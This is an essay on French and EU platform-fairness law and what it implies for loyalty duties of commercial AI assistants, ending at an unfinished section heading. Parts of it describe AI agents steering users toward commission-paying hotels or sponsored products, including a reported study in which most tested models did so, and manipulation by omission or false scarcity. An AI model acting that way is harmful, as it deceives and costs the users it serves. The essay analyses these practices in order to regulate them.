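# European platform-fairness duties and what they show about enforceable loyalty requirements for AI assistants

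## What loyalty means for platforms and for AI assistants

Platform-fairness duties legally require online intermediaries, such as search engines, marketplaces and booking sites, to deal openly with their users and with the businesses that sell through them. France wrote one into law in 2016 under the name *loyauté* (loyalty, or fairness), and the European Union began adding its own in 2019. Many of these rules concern how platforms decide which hotel or shop to list first, and whether payment affected the ranking.

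The same question now arises for AI assistants, which are general-purpose systems, such as ChatGPT, that answer, advise or act at a user's request. An assistant that acts on the user's behalf, for example by buying something, is called an AI agent. Some scholars and consumer groups want the companies that offer these systems (providers) to owe users a duty of loyalty like the one a lawyer owes a client. Europe's decade of experience with platforms is the closest thing to a test of that idea.

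### One hotel booking, four demands

Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a quiet double room near the station in Lyon for two nights, at no more than €150 a night. Two hotels fit equally well, one at €140 a night that pays the assistant's provider a 10% commission and one at €125 that pays no commission. The assistant books the €140 room. Over two nights, the user spends €30 more than necessary and the provider earns €28. The confirmation looks fine because the room is quiet, near the station and within budget.

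A sales commission creates a conflict of interest because it could lead the provider to favour something other than what serves the user. Riedl and Desai, in *AI Agents and the Law*, describe a shopper who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and picks the $450 offer because the agent's provider has a deal with that seller. They call this the "agentic loyalty problem" and distinguish it from malfunction, as when a shopping bot paid $31.43 for a dozen eggs, and from alignment, the effort to make a system act on its users' values and goals. Computer scientists usually consider an agent and the person instructing it, but the loyalty problem comes from another party, the company that deploys the agent and can bias it in the company's favour.

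"Loyalty" can make four different demands on that company: truth, disclosure, non-manipulation and priority for the user's interest.

The least demanding form of loyalty is truthfulness, which requires the service to be what the provider says it is. Booking the €140 room breaks the provider's promise if it advertised an assistant that compares every hotel in town and picks the best value, but may not if it advertised only an assistant that books rooms at partner hotels. *La loyauté des plateformes*, a note by France's digital advisory council (CNNum) on the bill behind the 2016 law, tied loyalty to transparency so that people could check a service's stated promise against its actual practice. The weakness of this requirement is that a provider can meet it by promising less.

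Under a disclosure rule, the provider must also tell the user about the commission. A line in the terms of service about possible payments from partners and a sentence beside the booking button stating that this hotel pays 10% and an equally suitable one costs €15 less are both forms of disclosure, but only the second would help the user save money. Someone looking at search results can see a "sponsored" label and scroll past it, but when an agent books without showing a list, a notice that arrives with the confirmation comes too late.

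Non-manipulation limits how the assistant may persuade the user. The provider may still take its commission, and may even recommend the hotel that pays it, but the assistant must not claim that one room is left when there are twenty, or ask three times whether the user is really sure about the cheaper place. Website designers have used such tricks for years. They are called dark patterns, which are interface designs that deceive or pressure people into choices they would not otherwise make. An assistant can also draw on the user's past conversations, such as a complaint last month about a sleepless night in a cheap hotel. It is harder to decide whether an assistant manipulates the user by never mentioning the €125 room. Nobody has pressured the user, yet the user would have chosen differently after seeing both rooms. Any rule against manipulation has to settle that case, because leaving out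 an option is probably the easiest way to favor a hotel that pays commission.

Priority means putting the user's interest first, and here the assistant should book the €125 room. Owens and Law (2026), in *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*, make the same argument about flights. In their view an agent should find the cheapest ticket that meets the traveller's criteria, whatever kickback another airline might pay. Their version is a little too easy, and so is the Lyon example, because it stipulates that the two hotels fit equally well. Give the €140 hotel thicker walls and the right answer becomes a matter of judgement, and a provider could then defend almost any booking. One way round this is to judge how the assistant chose instead of what it chose: whichever hotel it books, the commission must play no part. The dispute then turns on a question that has an answer, at least in principle.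 Would the assistant have booked the same room if the commission had been zero? (The law of human agents is stricter still, and generally bars an agent from keeping such a payment without the client's consent.)

An assistant can meet one of these demands while breaking another. It could get the user into the cheaper room by falsely claiming that the other hotel is full, which serves the user's interest but breaks the demand for truth. A provider could disclose its commission in full and still steer the user. The demands also require different evidence. An inspector can check truth by comparing the advertisement with the product, and may only need to look at the screen to check disclosure. Detecting manipulation requires the conversations themselves and some idea of how people respond to them. To check priority, the inspector has to know what the assistant would have done without the money,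 which a screenshot cannot show.

Providers can choose how much responsibility to take on. *Defining 'Loyalty' for AI Agents*, Consumer Reports' account of an April 2025 workshop at Stanford Law School, lists three models from the work of the lawyer Diana Stern. A "technology provider" supplies a tool and leaves all the risk with the user, as some current terms of service do. A "contractor" owes whatever the contract specifies. A "fiduciary" owes the full duty of loyalty, and is the only one of the three that accepts priority by default. In the EU, though, the ban on misleading or manipulating consumers applies whatever a provider's terms of service say.

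### How assistants earn money

While assistants lived mainly on subscriptions and investors' money, the hotel case was close to hypothetical. During 2026 it became much less so.

Advertising came first, when OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February for adults in the United States on its free tier and its cheap "Go" tier. By 21 October, the ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, on a service with over 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Annualised ad revenue reached $1 billion in under 200 days, according to the company's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In early December, its finance chief, Sarah Friar, put the rate at $3 billion, up from $2 billion before the holiday season, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate*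 (2026). The $3 billion figure follows the Cyber Monday spike, so the $2 billion figure is the safer guide.

Even $2 billion is only about 4% of the company's revenue. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports total revenue of roughly $50 billion a year, about the same as two months earlier and some 20% below internal expectations. Advertising is therefore a small but fast-growing part of a large business that has stalled, and a company in that position might be tempted to loosen its own rules.

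Those rules are fairly strict as written. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that ads do not influence answers, and that it labels them, separates them from the answer, and keeps them away from topics such as health and politics. The label meets a demand for disclosure. The promise of independent answers goes further and comes close to meeting a demand for priority, though OpenAI made it voluntarily. A regulator could still hold the company to that promise under the less strict demand for truth, as long as the promise stands.

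OpenAI keeps ads separate from answers, but the conversation still shapes which ads appear. OpenAI matches ads to the topic of the chat, past chats and the user's earlier reactions to ads. In February, it said it chose among competing advertisers by relevance to the chat. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that by October the system was using a language model to infer the user's intent from several turns of conversation and running auctions for the sponsored slots.

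An AI assistant is more like the hotel case when its provider charges fees on sales. Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent, on 8 September, and it can buy things inside WhatsApp for users in the United States (Rijo, 2026, *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp, US only*). On an earnings call on 21 October, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. More than 10 million people had used Muse by then (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*).

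The travel company Expedia announced in September that Muse would offer its hotel rooms, and the service went live in November, according to The Hotel Blueprint's *AI and Hotel Distribution in 2026* (2026). *Expedia Stock Fall on Muse* (2026), an earlier article on the same trade site, covered the deal's terms. According to trade-press reports, Expedia would remain the merchant of record, the company that takes the payment and handles refunds, but the public record did not establish the commission terms. A user of Muse is therefore in much the same position as the traveller to Lyon, and doesn't know whether one hotel is worth more to Meta than another.

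Google, by contrast, has let users in the United States finish a hotel booking inside AI Mode, its conversational search, and pay with Google Pay since 27 August. The "Continue on Google" button appears only beside hotels and booking sites that have integrated with the system, which had ten partners at launch (Rijo, 2026, *Google AI Mode completes hotel bookings with 10 partners in US rollout*). In November, Schwartz found the button in ordinary hotel results too (2026, *Google Hotel Search Listings With Continue On Google*). Even if no one pays a commission, making checkout easier for some hotels than for others can shift bookings toward them.

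Sometimes the assistant's provider is also the seller. Booking.com launched an AI travel agent, Lola, on 29 September, as Dent (2026) reported in *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent*. Walmart's chief executive told investors in April that shoppers who used its assistant, Sparky, spent roughly 35% more than those who did not. Owens and Law take this as a sign of where such assistants are heading. It may be, but the figure cannot show that Sparky steered shoppers, since people with long shopping lists may be more likely to use it. Their better evidence is a study from the University of Washington and Princeton, in which most of the models tested nudged users towards more expensive sponsored products when there was a commercial incentive.

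It is unclear how much of this affects ordinary bookings yet. The apps that the hotel chains Radisson and Motel 6 launched in ChatGPT in July help people find a room, but the hotel still handles payment. Constantin (2026), in *Hotels are moving into ChatGPT, but not the payment*, cites research by the consultancy Accenture in which only 9% of people wanted AI to buy for them. Expedia's chief executive, Ariane Gorin, said in November that AI agents had not yet changed customers' booking decisions, according to EconoTimes' *Expedia CEO Says AI Agents Have Yet to Change Booking Habits* (2026). Shopping through Muse and hotel checkout in AI Mode began only in the United States, whereas OpenAI opened self-service ad buying across Europe on 31 August, so European authorities will probably have to deal with sponsored answers before commissioned bookings.

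### The legal vocabulary

EU rules on these matters are either regulations, which apply directly and in the same words to companies in every member state, or directives, which set a result that each state must reach through its own legislation. The EU's general consumer-fairness law, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 (UCPD), is a directive, so a company that breaches it in France is technically breaching the French Consumer Code.

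A legislator can also choose between a general clause and a blacklist. A general clause prohibits a type of conduct in broad terms, which authorities and courts interpret case by case. The UCPD's general clause bans practices that fall short of professional diligence and are likely to cause material distortion, which means leading the average consumer to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. To use it in the hotel case, an authority would have to argue what standard of care the assistant's provider owes and show that a typical user would probably have booked elsewhere. A blacklist names specific practices that are always unlawful. The UCPD's list includes falsely stating that an offer will last only a very short time in order to rush the buyer. If the assistant did that, the authority would have to prove the false statement and its purpose, but not its effect on anyone. Companies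 can often design around a blacklist entry, which is harder to do with a general clause, but a case under a general clause takes longer to prove.

Who brings the case depends on the law. National authorities enforce consumer law. In France the main one is the DGCCRF, which covers competition policy, consumer affairs and fraud control. The European Commission, the EU's executive, helps coordinate the national authorities but cannot itself fine a company under the UCPD. It enforces the Digital Markets Act (DMA) against the largest platforms and supervises very large platforms and search engines under the Digital Services Act (DSA).

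An authority can end a case by imposing an administrative fine by its own decision, which the company may then challenge in court. In a settlement, the company pays or changes its conduct, and the case closes without a judgment. The company may also offer commitments, which are promises to the regulator that can become legally binding. A judge can order the company to stop and add a penalty for each day it does not. How a case ends matters most for general clauses, because their meaning builds up through reasoned decisions. A settlement usually produces no such decision, so an authority can collect a lot of money without clarifying what the clause forbids.

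In order of adoption, or of proposal for the last, these are the main French and EU laws that bear on the hotel case:

| Date | Law | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 May 2005 | UCPD | Bans unfair practices towards consumers, through a general clause and a blacklist |
| 7 October 2016 | Law for a Digital Republic (France) | Obliges platforms to give consumers fair, clear and transparent information, including on ranking |
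| 20 June 2019 | P2B Regulation | Makes platforms explain rankings and terms to the businesses that sell through them |
| 27 November 2019 | Modernisation Directive | Extends ranking information to consumers and blacklists undisclosed paid placement in search results |
| 14 September 2022 | DMA | Imposes fixed rules on the largest platforms, including a ban on favouring their own services in ranking |
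| 19 October 2022 | DSA | Covers platform design, advertising, recommendations and audits |
| 13 June 2024 | AI Act | Among much else, bans manipulative AI techniques that cause or are likely to cause significant harm |
| 11 November 2026 | Digital Fairness Act (proposal) | Would add a conflict-of-interest rule for AI agents that conclude contracts |

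## How French law defined platform loyalty

In France, platform loyalty began as a principle about how platforms should rank results. Parliament turned it into a duty to tell consumers how the ranking works, and in 2024 it reduced the number of companies with that duty.

### The principle of 2014

The fullest definition comes from *Le numérique et les droits fondamentaux* (2014), a study of digital technology and fundamental rights by the Conseil d'État. The Conseil is France's highest administrative court and also advises the government on draft laws. It started from net neutrality, the principle that telecoms operators should carry all traffic equally. A search engine cannot be neutral in that sense, because its job is to rank results. The Conseil therefore proposed that platforms owe their users loyalty instead.

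The Conseil d'État defined loyalty as providing a ranking or listing service in good faith, without trying to alter it or divert it to purposes unrelated to users' interests. (Listing, *référencement* in French, determines whether an offer appears, and ranking determines where.) A platform may choose its own criteria, but they must be relevant to giving the user the best service. The Conseil said this rules out, for example, favouring the platform's own businesses over competing services and ranking on the basis of partnership deals that the user does not know about.

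The second example is hard to reconcile with the main rule. If the problem with a partnership deal is that the user doesn't know about it, disclosure should fix it. But under the main rule, a commission should not affect the order of hotels even if the site discloses it on every page, because it has nothing to do with which hotel suits the traveller. The Conseil did not resolve this conflict. It wanted loyalty to work partly as a general obligation whose implications judges would work out as disputes came before them.

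The Conseil proposed a new legal category for companies that list or rank what others supply, from search engines and social networks to app stores and price comparison sites. Netflix and Spotify would fall outside it because they choose their own catalogues. Platforms in the category would owe loyalty both to the people who use them and to the businesses that sell through them, and in return would keep limited liability for other people's content. Under the EU's e-commerce directive of 2000, a company that stores such content has limited liability only if its role is technical and passive, and French courts had already refused to treat eBay and Google's search service that way.

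The Conseil thought France could hardly do this alone. The 2000 directive prevents member states from adding their own requirements in the field it coordinates, so the proposal called for a change to EU law.

France's digital advisory council (CNNum) had published its own ideas four months earlier, after consulting more than a hundred officials, companies, lawyers and researchers. Its *Neutralité des plateformes* (2014) applied loyalty mainly to data. Companies were to collect and use data fairly, and give users the means to check that they kept to their stated terms. For ranking, the council wanted guidelines that would let users tell advertising from information and notice when a platform personalised, favoured or demoted results. It also proposed rating agencies with the means to investigate platforms. Investors and public buyers could use the agencies' findings.

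Both bodies doubted that notices do much good by themselves. The Conseil d'État observed that people accept terms of service without reading them, and many of the experts it interviewed admitted doing so too. It considered this rational, because nobody can negotiate the terms and rival services impose similar ones. In its later note on the bill, CNNum complained that consumer law already required countless notices that consumers almost never read. It hoped that loyalty, a more flexible principle, would oblige platforms to inform people clearly, if necessary by giving them less to read.

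### What Parliament enacted

When the Conseil's study came out, the government had already announced a digital bill for 2015 and assigned CNNum to consult on it, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The bill became the Law for a Digital Republic of 7 October 2016, which regulates platforms mainly through three articles of the Consumer Code.

Article L.111-7 began by defining a platform operator as anyone who, in the course of business, offered the public an online service, free or paid. The service had to be based on either using algorithms to rank or list content, goods or services that others supply, or bringing parties together to sell, provide or share something. *Guide pratique des nouvelles obligations de transparence et loyauté*, from the law firm Soulier Avocats, names Amazon, Expedia, Airbnb, Facebook, Google, the car-sharing service BlaBlaCar and the comparison site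 LeLynx as examples.

The article then required these operators to give consumers "loyal, clear and transparent" information about how they list, rank and delist offers, as Soulier Avocats summarised it in an earlier note. Operators also had to disclose payments and ownership links that influence the result. In 2014 "loyal" had described the ranking service, but in the statute it describes the information. A platform that ranks in its own interest and openly says so therefore complies with article L.111-7, even though it breaks the Conseil d'État's rule.

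While the bill was still in Parliament, CNNum welcomed it for improving the information given to consumers, but said it enacted loyalty only partially because it did nothing for businesses that depend on a platform. CNNum wanted the dominant platforms to give these businesses reasonable notice of important changes to prices, content policies, technical access or ranking criteria. The final article still covered only consumers, and businesses were not covered until the EU's P2B Regulation in 2019.

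Parliament also considered how anyone would check. In January 2016 a committee of the National Assembly adopted a proposal by its rapporteur, Erhel (2016), in *Amendement n° CE182*, which had three parts:

- Platforms above a traffic threshold would write and publish good practices that go beyond their basic duties of clarity, transparency and loyalty.
- The DGCCRF, the French consumer authority, could investigate and compare these platforms. It would publish the results regularly, along with a list of platforms that broke their obligations.
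- For a trial period of three years, CNNum could run a citizens' platform to collect and compare users' opinions on whether operators met their duties, build tools for evaluating them, and publish its views.

Erhel presented the citizens' platform as a possible middle stage between self-regulation and control by the authorities. It looks like a cheaper, weaker version of the rating agencies of 2014. Users can report that a notice is missing or hard to understand, but even a thousand users comparing impressions could not tell what the ranking would have been without the commissions. CNNum was also not required to set up the citizens' platform, and the trial would have expired in October 2019 anyway.

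The good-practice duty, under which the largest platforms were to write their own standards of loyalty, became article L.111-7-1. The Consumer Code's fine for information failures did not cover it. When Parliament extended that fine to a new cybersecurity duty (*Loi n° 2022-309 du 3 mars 2022*), the list of articles subject to the fine still skipped from L.111-7 to L.111-7-2. A platform that published no good practices therefore risked no fine under that provision.

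Article L.111-7-2 requires anyone who collects, moderates or publishes consumers' online reviews, even as a sideline, to explain whether and how they check the reviews.

### The 2017 decrees applied to a hotel site

Three decrees of 29 September 2017 set out the details. Two, on platform information and on reviews, took effect on 1 January 2018. The third set the threshold for the good-practice duty at five million visitors a month.

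Take a comparison site that lists hotels in Lyon, earns a commission from some of them, lets users book, and shows guests' reviews. Going by the guide from Soulier Avocats and the text in French Business Law's *Article D111-7*, this is what the site had to publish from January 2018:

- **In a dedicated section, easy to reach from every page:** the rules for listing a hotel, the breaches that lead to its removal, and the default ranking criteria with their main parameters. The section must also mention any payment or ownership link that influences listing or ranking.
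- **On each results page:** the ranking criterion in use and its definition, or a link to the definition.
- **Beside each hotel concerned:** a notice that a payment or ownership link influenced its place.
- **In a section that users can read without logging in, because the site arranges bookings:** who may offer rooms and whether they are professionals, what kind of contract the user concludes, and any fee the user pays. The site must also explain who handles the payment, what guarantees it offers, and how it settles disputes.
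- **Beside the reviews:** whether the site checks them, the date of each review and of the stay, and how the site orders them.
- **In a section about reviews:** whether reviewers receive anything in return, and how long the site takes to publish a review and keeps it. If the site checks reviews, it must describe the checks, say whether reviewers can change what they wrote, and give its grounds for refusing a review.

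A site that breaks these rules can receive an administrative fine of up to €75,000 if an individual runs it and €375,000 if a company does, which is very little for a business the size of Expedia.

Now suppose the site publishes all of it. It calls its default order "Recommended" and defines this as a combination of price, guest rating and commission. It lists the €140 hotel, which pays commission, above the €125 one, which doesn't, and puts a small notice beside the €140 hotel. Article L.111-7 allows the site to keep the commission and let it determine the order. The site doesn't have to say how large the commission is, and the rules as they stood in 2017 required it to disclose the main ranking parameters but not their weights. It also doesn't have to offer an order that ignores commissions.

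The site could even list only hotels that paid it a commission. The €125 hotel would then vanish from the results, and the site would have to state the condition in its dedicated section. Since payment would now influence every listing on the page, every hotel could carry the same notice, and the notices wouldn't help users choose between them. The site could also buy a hotel and put it first, as long as it disclosed the ownership link. The Conseil d'État had given that kind of favouritism as an example of disloyalty, with no exception for platforms that disclose it.

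The disclosures still help. A traveller who sees both hotels and a clear notice can sort by price and book the cheaper one. The site has also put its ranking criteria in writing, so an inspector can compare them with its behaviour. If the page claims to sort by price but lists the more expensive hotel first, the site has contradicted its own criteria. CNNum wanted platforms' practice to match their promises in this way, though a label as vague as "Recommended" is much harder to contradict than "cheapest first".

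Even the duty to disclose can be hard to enforce, because it applies only when the payment or ownership link influences the result. This condition makes sense for a site that charges every hotel the same commission and sorts strictly by price, where a notice beside each room would be clutter. But a site with a more complicated formula can claim that commissions don't affect its ranking and leave out the notice. To prove otherwise, an inspector has to work out how the site would have ranked the hotels without the commissions, just as under a duty to put the user first. A rule requiring sites to disclose every commission, whatever its effect, would be easier to enforce but would lead to more notices that nobody reads.

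### What the 2024 law left in force

The Conseil d'État had warned that a French category of platforms would collide with EU law, and eventually it did, though with a newer law than the one the Conseil had in mind. The EU adopted the DSA in 2022. For the services it covers, the DSA harmonises the rules completely, so member states may not add to them unless it allows them to. France adapted its code through the law on securing and regulating the digital space, known as SREN, which the Journal officiel published as *Loi n° 2024-449 du 21 mai 2024*. Its article 52 made these changes:

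| Provision | From 2018 | After the SREN law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L.111-7, definition of a platform operator | Search engines, social networks, marketplaces, comparison sites and others | Repealed; the code now uses the DSA's definition of an online platform |
| L.111-7, information on ranking, payments and ownership links | All platform operators | Marketplaces and comparison sites only |
| L.111-7, information on listing and delisting | All platform operators | Comparison sites only |
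| L.111-7-1, good practices | Platforms with at least five million visitors a month | Repealed |
| L.111-7-2, online reviews | Anyone who collects, moderates or publishes consumer reviews | Still in force, with one cross-reference corrected |

The government had explained its reasoning a year earlier in the bill's impact study, *Étude d'impact Projet de loi visant à sécuriser et réguler l'espace numérique* (2023). French consumer rules that demanded more than the DSA from the companies it covers had to be removed, unless they implemented another EU law. The good-practice duty had to be removed because it applied from five million monthly visitors, whereas the DSA's extra duties for very large platforms start at 45 million users and differ in content.

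Marketplaces stayed under article L.111-7 because EU consumer law expressly lets member states require more information from them. Comparison sites stayed too. The DSA does not define them as intermediary services, so in the government's view its ban on extra national rules did not apply to them. Our hotel site is therefore still bound by nearly everything in the list above. A search engine or social network that is neither a marketplace nor a comparison site no longer owes its users anything under article L.111-7, though it still has duties under EU law.

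The government acknowledged in a footnote to the *Étude d'impact* that aligning the French definition with the DSA's did not seem possible without undoing advances of the 2016 law. The impact study also envisaged dropping the duty to explain listing and delisting, which tells users why a cheap hotel might be missing, but Parliament kept that duty for comparison sites.

The 2017 decree applies to operators mentioned in part I of article L.111-7, the part that Parliament repealed, and the impact study had not provided for a new decree. This gave companies an argument, probably a weak one, that the detailed rules on where to put the information no longer applied to anybody.

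The SREN law narrowed the French duty but attached much heavier penalties to some EU duties. Under the new article L.133-1, a marketplace commits a crime if it breaks the DSA's ban on dark patterns or its rules on identifying traders and informing consumers. The maximum penalty is two years in prison and a fine of €300,000, which a court can raise to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. The law left the maximum penalty for hiding a paid ranking under article L.111-7 at €375,000. A marketplace with a worldwide turnover of €1 billion could thus be fined up to €60 million for breaking the DSA rules, 160 times the maximum for hiding a paid ranking. An authority that wants a serious penalty for undisclosed commissions therefore has good reason to look for another legal basis, such as the ban on misleading commercial practices.

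The narrower definition also makes it less clear whether the law covers AI assistants. An assistant that suggests hotels in Lyon would easily have met the 2016 definition, because it uses algorithms to rank or list services that others supply. Under the 2024 text, its provider can argue that a general-purpose assistant is not a comparison site, which the law defines as a service that "consists in" providing information for comparing prices and characteristics. A court would have to decide whether to consider the assistant as a whole or only what it does when someone asks for a hotel.

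An agent that completes the booking is easier to classify as a marketplace. *Ordonnance n° 2021-1734 du 22 décembre 2021* defined a marketplace in the Consumer Code as a service using software that lets consumers conclude distance contracts with other traders or consumers. An agent that books a hotel room inside the chat seems to fit this definition. One that only recommends the hotel and sends the user elsewhere to pay may not, even if the provider earns the same commission.

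## How EU law regulates ranking, paid placement and manipulative design

Since the SREN law cut back article L.111-7, platforms in France owe most of their fairness duties under EU law. The EU adopted the five relevant acts between 2005 and 2022 for different purposes, so their rules overlap and often use different words for similar things. Some rules require platforms to disclose how they rank and who paid, one requires them to offer users an alternative, some forbid a particular result, and the broadest forbid manipulation.

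| Method | Provision | Who must comply | Core wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disclose | P2B Regulation, article 5 | Sites that connect businesses with consumers; search engines | "the main parameters determining ranking" and their relative importance |
| Disclose | P2B Regulation, article 7 | The same | "any differentiated treatment" of the provider's own goods or services |
| Disclose | Consumer Rights Directive, article 6a; UCPD, article 7(4a) | Marketplaces; sites that let consumers search several sellers' products | the main ranking parameters and their "relative importance" |
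| Disclose | DSA, article 26 | Online platforms | users can identify each advertisement "in real time", and who is behind it |
| Disclose | DSA, article 27 | Online platforms | "the main parameters used in their recommender systems" |
| Offer a choice | DSA, article 38 | Very large platforms and search engines | "at least one option" that is "not based on profiling" |
| Prohibit a result | DMA, article 6(5) | Gatekeepers | must not "treat more favourably, in ranking" their own services and products |
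| Prohibit a result | UCPD, blacklist entry 11a | Traders that provide search results | no results "without clearly disclosing" advertisements or payment for higher ranking |
| Prohibit manipulation | UCPD, article 5 | All traders dealing with consumers | no practice contrary to "professional diligence" that is likely to "materially distort" consumers' behaviour |
| Prohibit manipulation | DSA, article 25 | Online platforms | no interface that "deceives or manipulates" or impairs "free and informed decisions" |

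No provision in the table obliges a platform to rank in its users' interest, a duty the Conseil d'État wanted in 2014. The DMA comes closest by banning self-preferencing, which means treating one's own products or services better than rivals' in ranking or display.

### Disclosing the criteria and the payments

Article 5 of the P2B Regulation, which the European Union adopted in 2019, protects businesses, such as hotels on a booking site, rather than consumers. The site must set out in its terms the main ranking parameters (the criteria that decide the order of results) and the reasons for their relative importance. If hotels can pay, directly or indirectly, to improve their position, the site must explain how and describe the effect of payment. Search engines must make a similar description public, since they may have no contract with the websites they rank.

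The site can keep its algorithm secret, along with any information that would let someone deceive consumers by manipulating the results. It could probably comply by stating that commission is one of the main parameters but matters less than price and guest ratings. The owner of the €125 hotel in Lyon would then know that paying might help, but not whether a 10% commission would move the hotel up one place or twenty.

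Article 7 applies when the site competes with its own business customers. If the booking site owns a hotel, its terms must describe any better treatment it gives that hotel in ranking, fees or access to data, and state the main economic, commercial or legal reasons for it. A site that discloses the favouritism may continue it, as under the French rules.

Later in 2019, the Modernisation Directive gave consumers similar protection by amending two older laws. Under the Consumer Rights Directive, a marketplace must tell consumers the main ranking parameters and their relative importance before they are bound by a contract. Under the UCPD, the same information counts as "material" whenever a site lets consumers search the products of several sellers, even if they buy elsewhere, so the rule also covers comparison sites. Both laws require the information to be in a section that users can easily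 reach from the results page, and a general description is enough.

The two consumer rules require different proof. To act against a marketplace under the Consumer Rights Directive, an authority only has to show that the information is missing. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, it must also show that the omission is likely to change the average consumer's decision. An authority that can use either should therefore use the Consumer Rights Directive.

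The DSA adds duties for online platforms, services that store information for their users and disseminate it to the public, such as marketplaces, social networks and app stores. Companies with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover are generally exempt. Article 26 requires platforms to let users see, for every advertisement, that it is an advertisement, on whose behalf it appears, who paid for it if that is someone else, and the main parameters that determined who would see it. Article 27 covers recommender systems, the automated systems that suggest information or decide its order, including in search results. The platform's terms must explain which criteria matter most and why, and how users can change them. Unlike the P2B Regulation, article 27 does not specifically require platforms to explain how payment affects ranking.

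Under all these rules, an inspector can identify a missing or vague notice by reading the site. Proving that a description is inaccurate is harder, as it is under the French rules, because the inspector needs ranking data or a good outside test to show how much commission affects the ranking.

The P2B Regulation also largely let member states decide how to enforce it. A recital, part of the explanatory text before the articles, states that they need not enforce it on their own initiative or impose fines. A country could therefore leave a hotel to complain or sue for itself. The regulation voids terms that are unclear or omit the grounds for suspending a business, but it does not void terms for omitting a description of the ranking.

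### Offering a feed without profiling

Article 38 of the DSA goes beyond disclosure by requiring platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as very large to offer, for each recommender system, at least one version that does not use profiling. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person, such as their interests or behaviour.

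To prove a breach, the Commission has to show that the option is missing or still relies on profiling. It can easily check whether the option exists, but it needs technical information about what data the system uses to show that the option relies on profiling. It doesn't have to show that profiling harmed anyone.

The option need not be the default, and it concerns personal data rather than money. A very large booking site could offer a version that ignores the traveller's past searches and still put the €140 hotel first because of its commission. A similar rule for conflicts of interest would require the site to offer an order that ignores payments, but EU law has no such requirement. Such a rule would also help inspectors, who could compare the two orders to see what the payments changed.

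### Prohibiting a result

The DMA applies to gatekeepers such as Alphabet, Amazon and Booking, which the Commission has designated because many businesses depend on their services to reach customers. Article 6(5) forbids gatekeepers from ranking their own services and products more favourably than similar ones from third parties, even if they disclose that they do so.

The Commission must show that the gatekeeper offers a service or product of its own, that a third party offers a similar one, and that the gatekeeper treats its own better in ranking or in the related crawling and indexing. It doesn't have to prove that consumers chose differently or that competition suffered, as it would in an ordinary competition case. Disputes will probably be about what counts as a separate service. A search engine that answers a hotel query with a box of prices and photographs can argue that the box is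 just a better search result, while rival booking sites will regard it as a competing service in the best position on the page.

A recital of the DMA extends the meaning of ranking beyond position in a list to every form of relative prominence, including voice results and cases where the service presents only one result.

But article 6(5) would do little for the traveller in Lyon if both hotels are independent, because neither belongs to the gatekeeper. The article's second sentence might help, because it requires gatekeepers to apply "transparent, fair and non-discriminatory conditions" to ranking. The €125 hotel could argue that ranking by commission is unfair. That argument stretches the sentence, which is part of a rule about self-preferencing, and a gatekeeper that offers every hotel the same commission terms would have a decent defence.

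The UCPD's blacklist entry on paid ranking covers independent hotels and applies to companies of any size. It prohibits showing search results without clearly disclosing any advertisement or payment "specifically for achieving higher ranking". An authority has to prove that a consumer made a search, that a seller paid for a better position, and that the site didn't make this clear, but not that anyone was misled or booked the wrong room.

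It can be hard to tell whether a payment is made "specifically" for a higher ranking. According to a recital of the Modernisation Directive, payment can be indirect, such as a higher commission per sale, but general fees such as a listing fee don't count unless they are intended to buy a higher position. If the booking site charges every hotel 10%, it can describe the commission as the price of its service. If it offers a "preferred partner" programme at 15% in return for a better position, the extra commission is a payment for ranking. On the €280 stay in Lyon, the extra would be €14, and the site would have to disclose that the hotel had paid for a higher position.

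In an intermediate case, hotels negotiate different commissions with a site whose algorithm favours the hotels that are more profitable for it, but no contract mentions ranking. The site's operator can deny that anyone paid for a position. The authority would need internal documents or data showing that the commission secures a position in practice, so enforcing a blacklist ban can still require a difficult investigation.

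### Material distortion and the average consumer

An authority applying the UCPD first checks the blacklist. If no entry fits, it can argue that the practice is misleading, because of what the trader stated or left out, or aggressive, because of harassment, coercion or undue influence. If the practice is neither, the authority can still turn to the general clause in article 5.

Under the general clause, the authority must first prove a breach of professional diligence, which is one of two required elements. The directive defines professional diligence as the skill and care that consumers can reasonably expect of a trader, in line with honest market practice or good faith. It is the closest concept in EU consumer law to the French idea of loyalty. In a 2013 case about a travel agency's hotel brochure, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that an authority does not have to prove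 this breach if it proves that the practice is misleading.

The second is material distortion, which means that the practice must change consumers' decisions, or be likely to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make informed ones. "Decision" is broad and includes entering a shop as well as buying something there. The Commission's 2021 guidance applies the same reasoning to clicking through to a website or continuing to scroll, so an authority can bring a case about a manipulative screen even if nobody buys anything.

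The directive measures a practice's effect on the average consumer. *European court considers cognitive bias when applying average consumer test*, by the law firm Lewis Silkin, quotes the description of this consumer as "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". The benchmark is instead the average member of a clearly identifiable group if the practice is likely to affect only that group, its members are especially vulnerable to the practice, for example because of their age, and the trader could reasonably have foreseen this.

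In a hypothetical experiment applying the test, the booking site shows 1,000 travellers the hotels in order of price, and 350 book the €140 hotel. Another 1,000 see the €140 hotel first, labelled "Recommended", and 600 book it. The second screen raises bookings of the more expensive hotel by 25 percentage points, so 250 more travellers each pay €30 more than they needed to, or €7,500 in total.

This would be strong evidence that the order changes decisions, but it might not win the case. According to a recital of the UCPD, the average consumer test is not a statistical test, and courts have to judge the typical reaction. The site could argue that 75% of travellers would have booked the same hotel either way. The authority could answer that hardly anyone would knowingly pay €30 extra for an equally suitable room, and that a practice that changes one booking in four is likely to distort the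 decision. The directive doesn't specify what percentage would be enough.

### What Compass Banca changed

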